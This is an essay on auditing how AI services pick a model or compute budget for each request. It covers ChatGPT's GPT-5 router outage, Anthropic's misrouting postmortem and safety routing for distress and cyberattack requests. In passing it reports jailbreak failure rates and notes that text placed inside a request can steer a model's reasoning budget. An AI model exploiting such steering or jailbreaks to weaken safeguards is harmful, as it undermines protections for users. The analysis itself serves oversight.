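# Auditing AI systems that choose how much computation to spend on each request

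## How AI systems choose their own compute budgets, and why their errors are hard to see

Many deployed AI systems spend different amounts of computation on different requests. If one person asks a chatbot for the capital of Peru and another asks whether two medicines are safe together, a small model may answer the first in half a second while a large one works on the second for two minutes. The component that makes this choice is called a selector. For each request, it chooses which model to use or how much computation to grant, before anyone knows how hard the request is or how much harm a bad answer could do. The computation granted to a request is its budget, which can be set as a cap on output tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), a level of reasoning, or a number of network layers.

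Operators let AI systems choose their own compute budgets mainly to save money. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a selector that picks a model for each request. In the paper's benchmark data, the largest model cost about 66 times as much per request as the smallest. The selector cost a seventh as much as sending every request to the largest model, and it scored slightly higher on average. These results are a good reason to use selectors, but an audit has to find the cases where a selector chooses badly, which usually produce a fluent answer and no error message.

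### Where the choice happens

A router is a selector that chooses among different models before any of them starts to answer. It uses signals that take little computation to obtain. Moslem and Kelleher (2026), in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, list text length, rare words, idioms and complicated syntax among the rough indicators of difficulty. Other routers run a small classifier over the request or use a language model to judge it. RouteLLM, which they survey, chooses between two models by estimating the probability that the strong one's answer would beat the weak one's. Its training data included votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare the answers of two models. ChatGPT has also used a router, which OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes as choosing between a fast model and a slower reasoning model.

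A cascade runs a model that needs little compute first, then decides whether its answer is good enough. FrugalGPT, another system in the survey, tries a fixed list of models in order. After each attempt, a small scoring model rates the answer's reliability based on the request and the answer. If the score clears a threshold, the user gets that answer; otherwise the system tries the next model. A cascade has better information than a router because it can use a draft answer, but producing the draft takes compute, and the decision still depends on an estimate of quality. Some ways of estimating quality are poor. Moslem and Kelleher report a comparison of eight ways to measure a small model's uncertainty, in which models' stated confidence bore little relation to whether they were right, and classifiers that used the model's internal states did better.

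A single model can also make this choice. A reasoning model works through a problem before it answers by writing reasoning tokens, text that the user often never sees. In a mode Anthropic calls adaptive thinking, its Claude models can decide how many of these tokens to write. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a page of its developer documentation, a simple question may get no reasoning. Developers can set the reasoning effort on a scale from low to max, but this setting is only soft guidance. The firm limit is a cap on total output, which covers both reasoning and answer, so a long stretch of reasoning can leave too little room for the answer. A line at the end of a message asking the model to answer without deliberating suppresses reasoning on that turn, so anyone who writes the request, or text that ends up inside it, can influence the budget.

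Layer skipping works on a much finer scale. A language model is a stack of layers, often several dozen, and ordinarily every token passes through all of them. With layer skipping, a small gate uses the token's current internal representation to determine whether the token can bypass a layer, or leave the stack early if the prediction already looks settled. The "of" in "a dose of" probably needs fewer layers than the number that comes next. A 500-token answer from a network with 40 gated layers involves up to 20,000 of these decisions, far more than an operator would want to log.

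An operator can use several of these at once. For example, a router can send a request to a model that then chooses its own reasoning length. If the model stops reasoning too soon, a record of the router's choice would not show the error.

### One form for all of them

The same formula covers every case, more or less. Let $x$ be the request, $f(x)$ the cheap features that the selector extracts from it, and $a$ an action, meaning a model together with a budget. The selector picks

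$$a^*(x) = \arg\max_a \; \big[\, Q(f(x), a) - \lambda\, C(f(x), a) \,\big]$$

where $Q$ is the predicted quality of the answer, $C$ the predicted cost, and $\lambda$ a weight that the operator sets. The weight is an exchange rate: it fixes how much predicted quality the operator will give up to save one unit of cost. With only two models the formula shrinks to a threshold. The small model gets the request whenever

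$$Q_{\text{large}} - Q_{\text{small}} < \lambda\,(C_{\text{large}} - C_{\text{small}}).$$

*Cluster, Route, Escalate* (2026) describes a router called HybridLLM that works similarly. It predicts how much answer quality would drop if the small model handled a request, and uses the small model if the predicted drop is below a threshold.

Some systems come close to computing the full version. *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents SCRouter, which scores 144 actions for every request, each pairing one of 12 models with one of 12 token budgets. It estimates each action's cost in advance from the length of the request, the expected length of the answer and the model's prices. It then runs only the highest-scoring action.

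For a cascade, $f(x)$ also includes the draft answer, and the actions are to accept it or to escalate. Adaptive reasoning and layer skipping fit more loosely, because they don't require anyone to specify $Q$ or $C$. Instead, someone has trained the model or tuned a gate so that the system behaves roughly as if it were making this trade. An auditor can therefore ask a router's operator for the two scores behind a decision, but there may be no such scores for a model that stopped reasoning after forty tokens.

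Dekoninck and colleagues devised a method that combines routing with cascading and proved it optimal, but *Cluster, Route, Escalate* notes that the proof holds for the given estimates of quality and cost. If $Q$ in the formula is wrong about a kind of request, the optimal choice under $Q$ is wrong too.

### The value of computation

Putting a price on thought is a much older idea than language models. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, trace it to 1968, when James Matheson and I. J. Good independently proposed choosing computations by how much they could be expected to improve a decision. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the theory in the following decades, notably in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). Their agent has beliefs $b$ and can either act now or first perform some computation $c$, which will change its beliefs to $b'$. In the notation of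 De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, the value of that computation is

$$\mathrm{VOC}(c,b) = \mathbb{E}_{b'}\Big[\max_{a'} \mathbb{E}[U(a')\mid b'] - \max_{a} \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid b]\Big] - \mathrm{cost}(c).$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are actions in the world and $U$ is their utility. The bracketed term is the expected gain from choosing after the computation instead of before it. A computation that could not change the agent's choice therefore uses compute without any benefit. The agent should keep computing while some computation has positive value, and then act.

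Working this out exactly can easily take more computation than the computation being evaluated. As *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* describes it, Russell and Wefald precompiled part of the work so that the agent could estimate a computation's effect quickly at run time. A learned router follows a similar approach. Training makes the computationally heavy comparisons ahead of time, and the selector uses the resulting estimates. Such shortcuts can be biased in one direction, however. Hay and colleagues show that a rule that looks only one computation ahead tends to stop too early, because it often takes more than one computation to change a decision. Their theorems do not cover learned routers, but stopping too early is the more dangerous error.

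De Sabbata and colleagues applied the idea to language models. They rewarded each chain of reasoning for how much it raised the log probability of the correct answer, subtracted a penalty for each token, and then trained two small Llama models on the chains that scored best. The models wrote 23 to 32% fewer tokens than versions trained with STaR, a method that selects reasoning only by whether the answer is correct, and their accuracy was generally higher. But calculating the reward requires the correct answer, which the researchers had because they used exam-style datasets, and which an operator serving live traffic doesn't have.

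### What the log leaves out

Under-allocation gives a request a weaker model or a smaller budget than it needs, and over-allocation gives it more than it needs. People notice over-allocation because it raises the bill and the waiting time. Under-allocation reduces both, so it may at first look like an improvement. A silent failure is a wrong allocation that raises no error and leaves the overall metrics almost unchanged.

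The compute "needed" in those definitions can be a small amount, because a larger budget does not always make a model safer. Zhang and colleagues scored models separately on ordinary tasks and on security requests, where the right response was to refuse harm or resist a malicious instruction. As its budget grew to about 4,000 tokens, Qwen3-Coder-30B improved from 10.4% to 79.4% on ordinary tasks, but its score on security requests peaked at a budget of 120 tokens. The model that ranked first on security ranked ninth of twelve on ordinary tasks. A selector that has learned to send difficult requests to the model with the best general scores can therefore misallocate a dangerous request while appearing to give it ample resources.

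These errors are hard to find afterward because the operator sees only the result of the action the selector took. If the small model answered, the log holds its answer but not what the large model would have written. Wei and colleagues call this bandit feedback, after the gambler who learns the payout only of the slot machine he played. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) describes the problem in the terms of a medical trial, where the request is the patient, the model is the treatment, and the outcomes under the other treatments stay unobserved.

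A definition from *Causal LLM Routing* (2025) shows exactly which piece is missing. The regret of a router $f$ is

$$\mathrm{Regret}(f) = \mathbb{E}[Y(t^*)] - \mathbb{E}[Y(f(X))]$$

where $Y(t)$ is how well model $t$ does on the request and $t^*$ is the best model for that request. If the operator can grade the answers, the log supplies the second term. The first term needs results from models that never ran. Researchers get around this by running everything: Zhang and colleagues put each of roughly 41,600 requests through all 144 actions, which came to about 6 million responses. Doing that in production would cost far more than the selector could ever save.

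It is tempting to compare the models' failure rates in the log instead, but the selector has already sorted the requests. Suppose it works well and sends the hard ones to the large model. The log might then show the large model failing on 5% of its requests and the small one on 1% of its own, even if the large model would have done better on both piles. Someone who read those figures naively would send more traffic to the small model. (Statistical methods can recover part of the missing comparison, under assumptions.)

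Complaints reveal only some of these errors. An operator can learn from an obviously bad answer if the user retries or switches models, but someone who gets a confident wrong answer about a medicine has no particular reason to do either.

### A hundred thousand requests

The trace can be small, as in this made-up but plausible example. A service handles 100,000 requests a day, of which 1,000 are safety-critical, meaning that a bad answer could cause serious harm, whether or not the request is hard. The small model fails on 8% of these 1,000 requests and the large one on 1%. If all 1,000 go to the large model, about 10 fail each day. If the selector starts sending 600 of them to the small model, about 48 fail there and 4 fail on the large model, for a total of 52.

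To see what happens to the overall figure, assume that the other 99,000 requests fail 3% of the time in both cases.

| | All 1,000 to the large model | 600 to the small model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-critical failures per day | 10 | 52 |
| Failure rate on safety-critical requests | 1.0% | 5.2% |
| All failures per day | 2,980 | 3,022 |
| Overall failure rate | 2.980% | 3.022% |

Dangerous failures have increased fivefold, but the overall failure rate has risen by only 0.042 percentage points. The 3% is arbitrary, and the 0.042 doesn't depend on it. The daily total of failures varies by about 54 in either direction by chance alone, so an extra 42 would be hard to notice. An analyst who compared the two weeks before the change with the two weeks after would find a difference of about two standard errors. That is barely enough to suggest a real change, and only if nothing else about the traffic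 changed during those four weeks.

If bad answers to safety-critical requests were counted separately, one day's data would be enough to show the change, because the count has jumped from its usual 10, give or take 3, to 52. But the operator would need to know which 1,000 requests were safety-critical and which answers to them were bad. If the operator had a reliable way to recognise safety-critical requests that took little computation, the selector could have used it too. A selector and a monitor that rely on the same features will tend to miss the same requests.

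### Three questions for an audit

Conformity means that the selector did what its designers intended. An auditor can often check it without judging any of the models' answers. Given a frozen copy of the selector and a log of what it did, the auditor reruns the logged requests and checks that the selector takes the same actions and that each model's share of the traffic matches what the design implies. These checks reveal bugs and misconfigurations.

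Whether the design was right is harder to establish, because a selector can follow its design perfectly and still do harm. Suppose that in the earlier example the small model uses 1 unit of compute per request and the large one 10, with $\lambda$ at 0.01. On a safety-critical request, the small model scores $0.92 - 0.01 = 0.91$ and the large one $0.99 - 0.10 = 0.89$. The selector picks the small model, even though every prediction is exactly correct. It would do the same for all 1,000 such requests, and 80 a day would fail. The fault is that $Q$ counts a dangerous failure the same as a trivial one, so the selector picks the small model at any $\lambda$ above about 0.008. SCRouter addresses this by predicting ordinary quality and security separately and weighting them by the estimated chance that the request is security-sensitive.

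Designing a router also involves deciding whose costs count. *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (2026) studies when the routing that minimises an operator's costs also serves the user, which implies that sometimes it doesn't. Hu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) found in *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails* that a router can pass an audit and then break the same limits on new requests, so one successful check is not enough to settle the design.

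Finally, the auditor checks whether the chosen model answered well by grading its answers, as in any evaluation of a model. These grades are weak evidence about the selector. The small model gets 92% of the safety-critical requests right, so a misrouted request can still get a good answer. A bad answer doesn't prove misrouting either, because the large model sometimes fails too. Of the 600 requests that went to the small model, 48 failed, but about 6 would have failed on the large model as well. Misrouting therefore accounts for a net 42 failures a day, which nobody can identify from the log alone.

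How well someone can answer these questions depends on their access to the system. The operator knows the design, including $\lambda$, and can record the features, the scores, the chosen action, the cost and the answer. It can also make shadow runs, in which it answers a request again with another model or budget, without showing the user, and compares the results. Shadow runs are the most direct way to obtain the missing counterfactual, but the operator has to pay for each one. Unless somebody labels the traffic, the operator does not know which requests were safety-critical.

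An appointed auditor sees what the operator hands over. With a sample of answers, the auditor can do little more than grade the models. With a log of actions and a frozen selector, the auditor can carry out the conformity check. To judge the design, the auditor also needs the right to commission shadow runs and a set of safety-critical requests that the operator did not choose.

Users see one answer and how long it took, though some see a little more. A developer who pays for access to Claude can see whether a reply contains a block of reasoning and, according to Anthropic, how many tokens went into it, but not whether that was enough. Users of a chat product may not know that a choice took place at all. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reported that many users took GPT-5 for a single model when it came out. A suspicious user can ask again,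 but the second request may go to a different model, and without a label on the answers the user can't tell whether the difference came from the selector or from chance.

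## Two routing faults of August 2025: ChatGPT and Claude

In August 2025, users of both ChatGPT and Claude got worse answers because their requests went to the wrong place. ChatGPT's router broke on August 7, the day OpenAI released GPT-5, and stayed broken for part of the day. On August 5, Anthropic's systems had started sending a small share of Claude requests to the wrong servers, and the company took a month to deploy a fix. The main symptom in both cases was a worse answer, so users had little definite to report.

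### The GPT-5 router

Before GPT-5, ChatGPT users picked a model from a menu. Fortune (2025) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called that menu a "very confusing mess" at a press briefing and presented the router as the solution.

The router chose between a fast model, gpt-5-main, and a slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. Each had a mini version that took over once a user reached a usage limit, so the choice of model also depended on how much a person had already used ChatGPT. A user who had reached the limit got a mini model whether they asked about drug interactions or the capital of Peru.

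The router chose between the fast model and the slow one based on the type of conversation, its complexity, whether the request needed tools such as web search, and any explicit instruction. Users who knew the router existed could therefore influence the choice with an instruction such as OpenAI's example, "think hard about this".

OpenAI kept training the router on live use and named three signals: when users switched models, how often they preferred one response to another, and measured correctness. A switch from the fast model to the slow one is useful evidence that the router allocated too little computation. But according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, only paying users had a menu for switching models at launch, so this evidence must have come mainly from them. Preference is a weaker signal because users can prefer a confident answer that is wrong. Correctness is better where OpenAI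 can check the answer, but many of the questions people ask ChatGPT have no reference answer.

The router's choice affected safety as well as quality. OpenAI tested the two models separately with jailbreaks, prompts that try to get a model to produce content it should refuse. On prompts about non-violent crime, gpt-5-main gave an unsafe answer 6.6% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 0.5%. On prompts about violence, the rates were 5.2% and 0.1%. ChatGPT's overall failure rate therefore depended on how the router divided such prompts between the models. If it sent 20% of the prompts about non-violent crime to gpt-5-main and the rest to gpt-5-thinking, about 1.7% would get an unsafe answer. If it sent 80% to gpt-5-main, about 5.4% would.

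The slower model was also more accurate on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Without web access, gpt-5-thinking answered 55% correctly and gpt-5-main answered 46%. But someone who asked a few such questions on launch day could hardly have told from the answers which model was responding.

### Launch day

In a post on August 8, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) copied to his blog, Altman wrote that the router, which he called the "autoswitcher", had been "out of commission for a chunk of the day", and that as a result GPT-5 "seemed way dumber". He didn't say when the outage started or ended, what share of requests it affected, what caused it, or which model answered while the router was down. It was presumably the fast model, since sending everything to gpt-5-thinking would have made ChatGPT slower rather than dumber.

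In the same post, Altman announced changes to the decision boundary, the line between requests that get the fast model and requests that get the slow one. Moving the boundary changed the router's design, whereas the outage was a failure that a conformity check would detect. OpenAI repaired the router and moved the boundary at about the same time, so a user whose answers improved on August 8 could not tell which change had helped. Altman also promised to double the GPT-5 usage limits for subscribers to Plus, the cheaper of the main paid plans, which would delay the switch to a mini model.

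It is hard to tell from the complaints how much damage the outage did, because a count of angry messages on August 7 would have included people who were unhappy with GPT-5 for other reasons. One critic in Goldman's *Fortune* article thought the core problem was that GPT-5 didn't feel like a leap over its predecessors, which repairing the router would not have fixed. Other users found the model too reserved, so OpenAI made its default personality warmer a week after launch.

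Altman promised to make it clearer which model was answering. A few days later, the technology news site The Decoder reported that users could hover over the Regenerate button to see which model had written an answer. In October, OpenAI said ChatGPT would continue to tell users which model was active if they asked. If the label had been there on launch day, users could have reported that the fast model was answering their hardest questions. That would have been much more useful to engineers than reports that ChatGPT seemed stupid. But the label shows only which model answered, not how much it reasoned.

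### What became of automatic switching

OpenAI gradually gave the choice back to users over the following 13 months. The main steps, from its release notes, were these.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| August 12, 2025 | Users can choose Auto, Fast or Thinking |
| September 17, 2025 | Paying users can set how long GPT-5 Thinking reasons; the default for Plus drops from Extended to Standard |
| November 12, 2025 | Auto continues with GPT-5.1, whose fast model now also reasons a little on harder questions |
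| December 11, 2025 | Automatic switching to a reasoning model ends for the Free and Go plans |
| March 17, 2026 | For paying users, Auto moves out of the main menu and becomes a setting |
| June 10, 2026 | On Plus and Pro, the menu lists levels of reasoning; a setting lets Instant, the fast option, switch to Medium |
| September 14, 2026 | Automatic switching from Instant to reasoning ends for Plus and Pro, except that ChatGPT can still switch for safety purposes |

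The removal in December 2025 affected users on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. The Decoder reported it at the time, and OpenAI's notes for December 11 confirm it. Free users would get the fast model by default but could still select Thinking from a menu. OpenAI wrote that it wanted to "maximize choice", and told *WIRED* that these users preferred the standard chat experience.

The Decoder suggested that cost was another reason. Shortly after launch, Altman had said that the router had raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Whether a router saves money depends on what it replaces. It costs less than sending every request to the largest model, but ChatGPT's router replaced a menu on which hardly any free users had chosen a reasoning model. As far as The Decoder reported, OpenAI did not name cost as a reason,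 so this is an inference, though the figures support it fairly well.

Some requests still received too little computation after the router was removed. If free users went back to their earlier habits, most of the increase in reasoning would have disappeared, including on requests that needed it. People choosing from a menu also have to guess how hard a question is before seeing an answer, and many never open the menu.

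Paying users kept automatic switching for longer, but it became harder to see. TechRadar's *ChatGPT facilite enfin le choix du bon modèle* described the menu in spring 2026, when automatic selection was on by default but its setting was under an option called Configure. Instant then ran on GPT-5.3 and Thinking on GPT-5.5. Switching between them changed the model version as well as the amount of reasoning, so anyone comparing their answers could not attribute the difference to reasoning alone.

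A smaller fault in early 2026 shows that a manual setting can go wrong too. On January 10, OpenAI reduced the thinking time of the Standard and Light settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking because it had observed that users preferred faster answers. The same update unintentionally reduced Extended, the setting for users who wanted more reasoning. Until OpenAI restored it on February 4, 25 days later, users who chose Extended could get a smaller budget than before while the screen still showed "Extended". OpenAI has not published how large the reduction was or how it found the mistake.

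By the end of October 2026, most ChatGPT users set the amount of reasoning themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes levels from Instant to Extra High, plus a Pro option for difficult tasks. Business customers still have a setting that lets ChatGPT add reasoning automatically when Instant is selected.

Some automatic choices remain for everyone else. Since April 2026, OpenAI has offered "Fast answers", which lets ChatGPT respond more quickly to common factual questions when it has a high-confidence answer ready. Users can turn this off. Usage limits also still change the model. For example, a subscriber on the $200 plan who reaches the weekly GPT-6 Pro limit moves automatically to GPT-5.6 at Medium. Heavy users may soon reach their limits more often, because OpenAI planned to put advanced reasoning, its Work agent and its coding tool Codex under one shared allowance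 from December 2026, according to ifanr's *ChatGPT即将到来的大更新，为何让老用户集体破防* (2026).

### Claude requests on the wrong servers

OpenAI's public account of its outage is a few sentences long. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on September 17, 2025, is far more detailed and lets readers follow a fault from beginning to end.

A context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. In August 2025 Anthropic was preparing to offer Claude Sonnet 4 with a window of one million tokens, and had set aside servers for it. From August 5, a bug sent these servers some shorter requests that belonged on the ordinary servers, and those requests got worse answers. Anthropic did not explain why the long-context servers handled short requests badly.

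The bug at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing, the process that spreads requests over many machines, unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

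This was a fault in how requests were assigned to servers. Anthropic's systems had not misclassified hard requests as easy, and nothing in the postmortem suggests that users got a different model or a smaller computation budget. For an auditor, however, the fault resembles a bad router, because each request went to one of two places, one of them gave worse answers, and users couldn't see which one had handled their request.

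The assignment was also "sticky", so after one request went to a wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. Suppose a user sends 50 messages in five conversations of ten, and 0.8% of assignments are wrong. The user gets 0.4 bad messages on average, whether the system assigns each message separately or whole conversations at once. With separate assignment, the user has a 33% chance of getting any bad messages, and an affected user will probably get only one or two. Assigning whole conversations lowers that chance to about 4%, but an affected user gets ten in a row.

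Sticky assignment therefore gives a few users repeated bad answers and leaves most users unaffected. Asking again is also less likely to help, because the new request will probably go to the same server. Anthropic described the reports it received as confusing and contradictory, as one would expect if some users had long runs of bad answers while others saw normal performance.

The share of misrouted requests also varied by platform. On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that also offers Claude, it peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. On Google Cloud's Vertex AI, it stayed below 0.0004%. A careful outsider who tested Claude through Vertex AI in late August would almost certainly have found nothing wrong, but that result would not have held for Anthropic's own service.

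### Why Anthropic took a month

Users began reporting worse answers in early August. Anthropic could not easily distinguish these reports from normal variation in feedback, and began investigating only in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. Negative reports spiked on August 29, the day of the load-balancing change, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the two.

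Before a release, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers make spot checks, and deploys the change to a small group first. These checks did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. For example, a coding agent that writes a faulty line may notice the failed test and fix the line. The task still counts as a success on the benchmark, and the only effect on the user is a longer wait. Anthropic also admitted that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

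Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can look at conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. Most users would want these limits, but they meant the engineers couldn't simply open the bad conversations and look for what they had in common. However, the length of each request and the server that handled it would have identified this bug, and engineers can examine both without reading the conversation.

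Two other bugs made the problem harder to diagnose. On August 25 Anthropic introduced a configuration error on some of its servers that occasionally made Claude produce very unlikely tokens, such as Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an English answer. Anthropic rolled the change back eight days later, on September 2. This symptom was much easier to recognise than a vaguely worse answer, which partly explains why Anthropic fixed the bug faster than the routing fault, but users were also already complaining and an investigation was starting when the bug appeared.

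The third bug came from an approximate method that Anthropic used to save computation. Claude writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token and drawing one at random from the likelier candidates, which this method was meant to find quickly. With certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together, it returned completely wrong results and could drop the likeliest token. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the problem until Anthropic, believing it had fixed the underlying cause, removed the workaround on August 26. The same prompt could then work once and fail the next time, depending on which operations ran before it and whether engineers had their debugging tools switched on.

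These bugs affected different models on different platforms at different rates, so the reports did not point to a single cause. Anthropic deployed its fix for the misrouting on September 4. It finished rolling the fix out to its own platform and Google's by September 16, and to Amazon's by September 18.

Anthropic then replaced its approximate method of choosing tokens with an exact one, accepting a small loss of efficiency, and developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish a working version of the system from a broken one. It said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the servers that real users reach, and promised tools for investigating user feedback without weakening privacy. It also asked users to keep reporting bad answers.

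Anthropic also said that it never reduces the quality of its models because of demand, time of day or server load. The postmortem is consistent with this, since a bug and a routine change are enough to explain the misrouting. But a user who got a bad answer on August 31 could not have told a load-balancing accident from a deliberate reduction in quality, and only someone with access to Anthropic's records could check the claim.

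### What would have caught the faults sooner

| | ChatGPT's router | Claude's server assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Part of August 7 | August 5 to September 4, when Anthropic deployed the fix; up to two weeks more on some platforms |
| Share of traffic | Not published | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Who noticed | Users noticed worse answers; OpenAI has not said how its staff found the cause | Users reported worse answers; Anthropic's investigation found the cause |
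| Public explanation | The next day | 43 days after the fault began |
| Measurement that would have helped | Share of requests that the router sends to the reasoning model | Number of short requests on long-context servers |

The measurements in the last row don't require grading any answers. Suppose ChatGPT's router normally sends 7% of requests to the reasoning model. In a sample of 1,000 requests, about 70 should go to that model, give or take 8. If the router breaks and sends everything to the fast model, the count drops to zero. A busy service would collect a sample that size very quickly. OpenAI may well have had an alarm of this kind, because its staff evidently identified the fault within a day.

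Such an alarm would have been hard to rely on on launch day, because OpenAI had no earlier traffic from which to learn the normal share. It could instead have used test requests, which don't require that history. The phrase "think hard about this" was supposed to influence the router, so a program could have sent hard questions containing it through the public version of ChatGPT every few minutes and checked which model replied. A run of replies from the fast model would have been a strong sign of trouble.

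For Claude, the best check would have been to count the short requests sent to long-context servers. That count should have been close to zero, so even 0.8% of Sonnet 4's traffic would have stood out. This would only have worked if Anthropic recorded each request's length together with the type of server that handled it, which the postmortem doesn't mention.

Anthropic's plan to run quality evaluations on live servers is sensible, but it would probably have caught the fault much later than counting misrouted requests would have. Suppose an evaluation sends 1,000 questions through the live system, and Claude normally fails 10% of them but fails 30% on the wrong servers. (These rates are invented, because Anthropic has not published how much worse the answers were.) With 16% of requests misrouted, failures would rise from about 100 to 132. That increase would be noticeable, since chance alone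 moves the total up or down by about 9 or 10. With 0.8% misrouted, the evaluation would find only one or two extra failures, which nobody would notice. Repeating the evaluation every day would help, but at that level the fault could still go unnoticed for weeks.

These counts work because an engineer can say in advance where each request should go. OpenAI could not have used them to check whether its decision boundary was in the right place. Altman said the new boundary would give people the right model more often, but he didn't say how OpenAI had measured that.

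## Switching models when a request looks dangerous

Less than a month after ChatGPT's router outage, OpenAI announced that it would also use the router as a safeguard, moving a conversation to a different model when the user seemed to be in distress. In February 2026, OpenAI applied the same idea to Codex, its coding tool, where an older model took over requests that looked like preparation for a cyberattack.

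When a safety classifier keeps a request from the model originally selected, a fallback model answers instead. In ChatGPT, OpenAI expects the fallback to handle the conversation more carefully than the model the user chose. In Codex, OpenAI deliberately uses a weaker fallback to limit what attackers get. A developer whom the classifier flags by mistake gets the same weaker model, which is ordinary under-allocation.

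### Distress in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2, 2025) announced that the router would send some conversations to a reasoning model, such as GPT-5-thinking, when ChatGPT's systems detected signs of acute distress. This would happen whichever model the user had picked, so someone who had chosen GPT-4o, an older model whose warmth many users liked, could get an answer from a different one.

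OpenAI's reason was that its reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and resist adversarial prompts better. It trains them with deliberative alignment, which teaches them to reason about written safety guidelines before answering. In GPT-5's jailbreak tests, gpt-5-thinking gave far fewer unsafe answers than gpt-5-main, which supports part of OpenAI's claim. But those tests measured whether a model withheld harmful content. A person in distress also needs a model that notices indirect signs and responds kindly, and a low jailbreak rate is weak evidence that a model will do so.

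By late September, OpenAI was testing the system with a broader trigger. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", the system might switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such conversations (quoted in Willison, 2025). These topics, which include breakups and the death of a pet, come up more often than acute distress, which is rare.

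Turley also said that the router chooses a model for each message and that a switch is temporary. Suppose a person sends five messages in a row that show distress, and the detector has an independent 90% chance of catching each one. It will almost certainly catch at least one, but it has only a 59% chance of catching all five. If it catches only some, the person gets advice from two models with different styles in the same conversation. According to OpenAI's announcement, the router uses the conversation's context, which should make a miss less likely once earlier messages have shown distress.

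ChatGPT didn't announce these switches. The Decoder described tests by a user called Lex, in which harmless emotional or personal prompts, and questions about the model's persona or awareness, often went to a model named gpt-5-chat-safety. Other users reported similar results, and some found another model, gpt-5-a-t-mini, that seemed to answer prompts that might involve something illegal. The tests don't measure how often harmless messages triggered the switch across ChatGPT, because the prompts weren't a random sample of its traffic.

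Many objections were about control. Some users accused OpenAI of treating adults like children, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT*. The Decoder reported a similar but more specific worry from critics, that the switching blurred the line between protecting children and restricting everyone. A user who had picked GPT-4o for its manner could also reasonably feel that their choice of model no longer meant much.

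### What the October tests covered

On October 3, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default fast model, to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on October 27, compares that version with the one from August 15. In most of the tests, another language model checked the answers for content that OpenAI's policies disallow, and the score is the share of answers in which it found none.

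| Test | August 15 version | October 3 version |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health (delusions, psychosis, mania) | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm: intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm: instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |
| Extremism | 93.3% | 92.5% |
| Jailbreaks about non-violent crime | 92.6% | 95.7% |
| Jailbreaks about violence | 94.2% | 96.8% |
| SimpleQA: correct answers | 46% | 44% |

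The gains on mental health and emotional reliance are very large, but OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. The August version's low scores therefore partly reflect how OpenAI chose the questions, and they don't show that ChatGPT had been giving unacceptable answers to 73% of people with signs of psychosis.

The addendum tested the models but not the switching between them. Every test conversation went straight to the version being tested, so no router had to recognise that anything was wrong. An auditor therefore can't use the results to determine how often ChatGPT misses a person in distress, or how often it switches someone who is fine. The comparison also omits GPT-5-thinking, the reasoning model that OpenAI had named as a destination for switched conversations.

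OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published the same day, has slightly more direct evidence. Psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 answers to difficult conversations. Compared with GPT-4o, the new GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired answers on self-harm and suicide, 42% fewer on emotional reliance and 39% fewer on other serious mental health problems. These figures give a rough estimate of the benefit when the router correctly moves a user from GPT-4o to the new GPT-5. The estimate is rough because the raters agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time and OpenAI had selected the conversations for difficulty.

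OpenAI also estimated that answers falling short of its standards on suicide and self-harm had dropped by 65% in actual use. It was rolling out both the improved model and "additional safeguards" at the time. If those safeguards included the safety routing, the 65% combines the effects of the routing and the improved model, and readers can't separate them using the published figure.

Improving the default model also makes the detector less important. Let $r$ be the share of crisis messages that the detector catches, $s$ the fallback's failure rate and $d$ the default model's. The failure rate on crisis messages is then

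$$r s + (1-r)\,d.$$

Suppose the detector catches 80% of dangerous requests and the fallback fails on 5% of those it receives (both numbers are invented). The overall failure rate is then 18.5% if the default model is the August version, which failed 72.7% of the time on the mental health test, and 5.5% if it is the October version, which failed 7.4% of the time. A perfect detector would have lowered the August system's rate to 5%, so OpenAI's update achieves nearly the same result without switching any more users. The rates on real traffic are surely different, but the reasoning holds wherever the default model could be improved a lot.

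### False alarms per million messages

OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent and that 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That makes 500 and 100 messages in every million. Some messages belong to both groups, so the number of crisis messages lies between 500 and 600. The calculation below uses 600. (Another 0.03% suggest a heightened attachment to ChatGPT, which is worrying but usually less urgent.)

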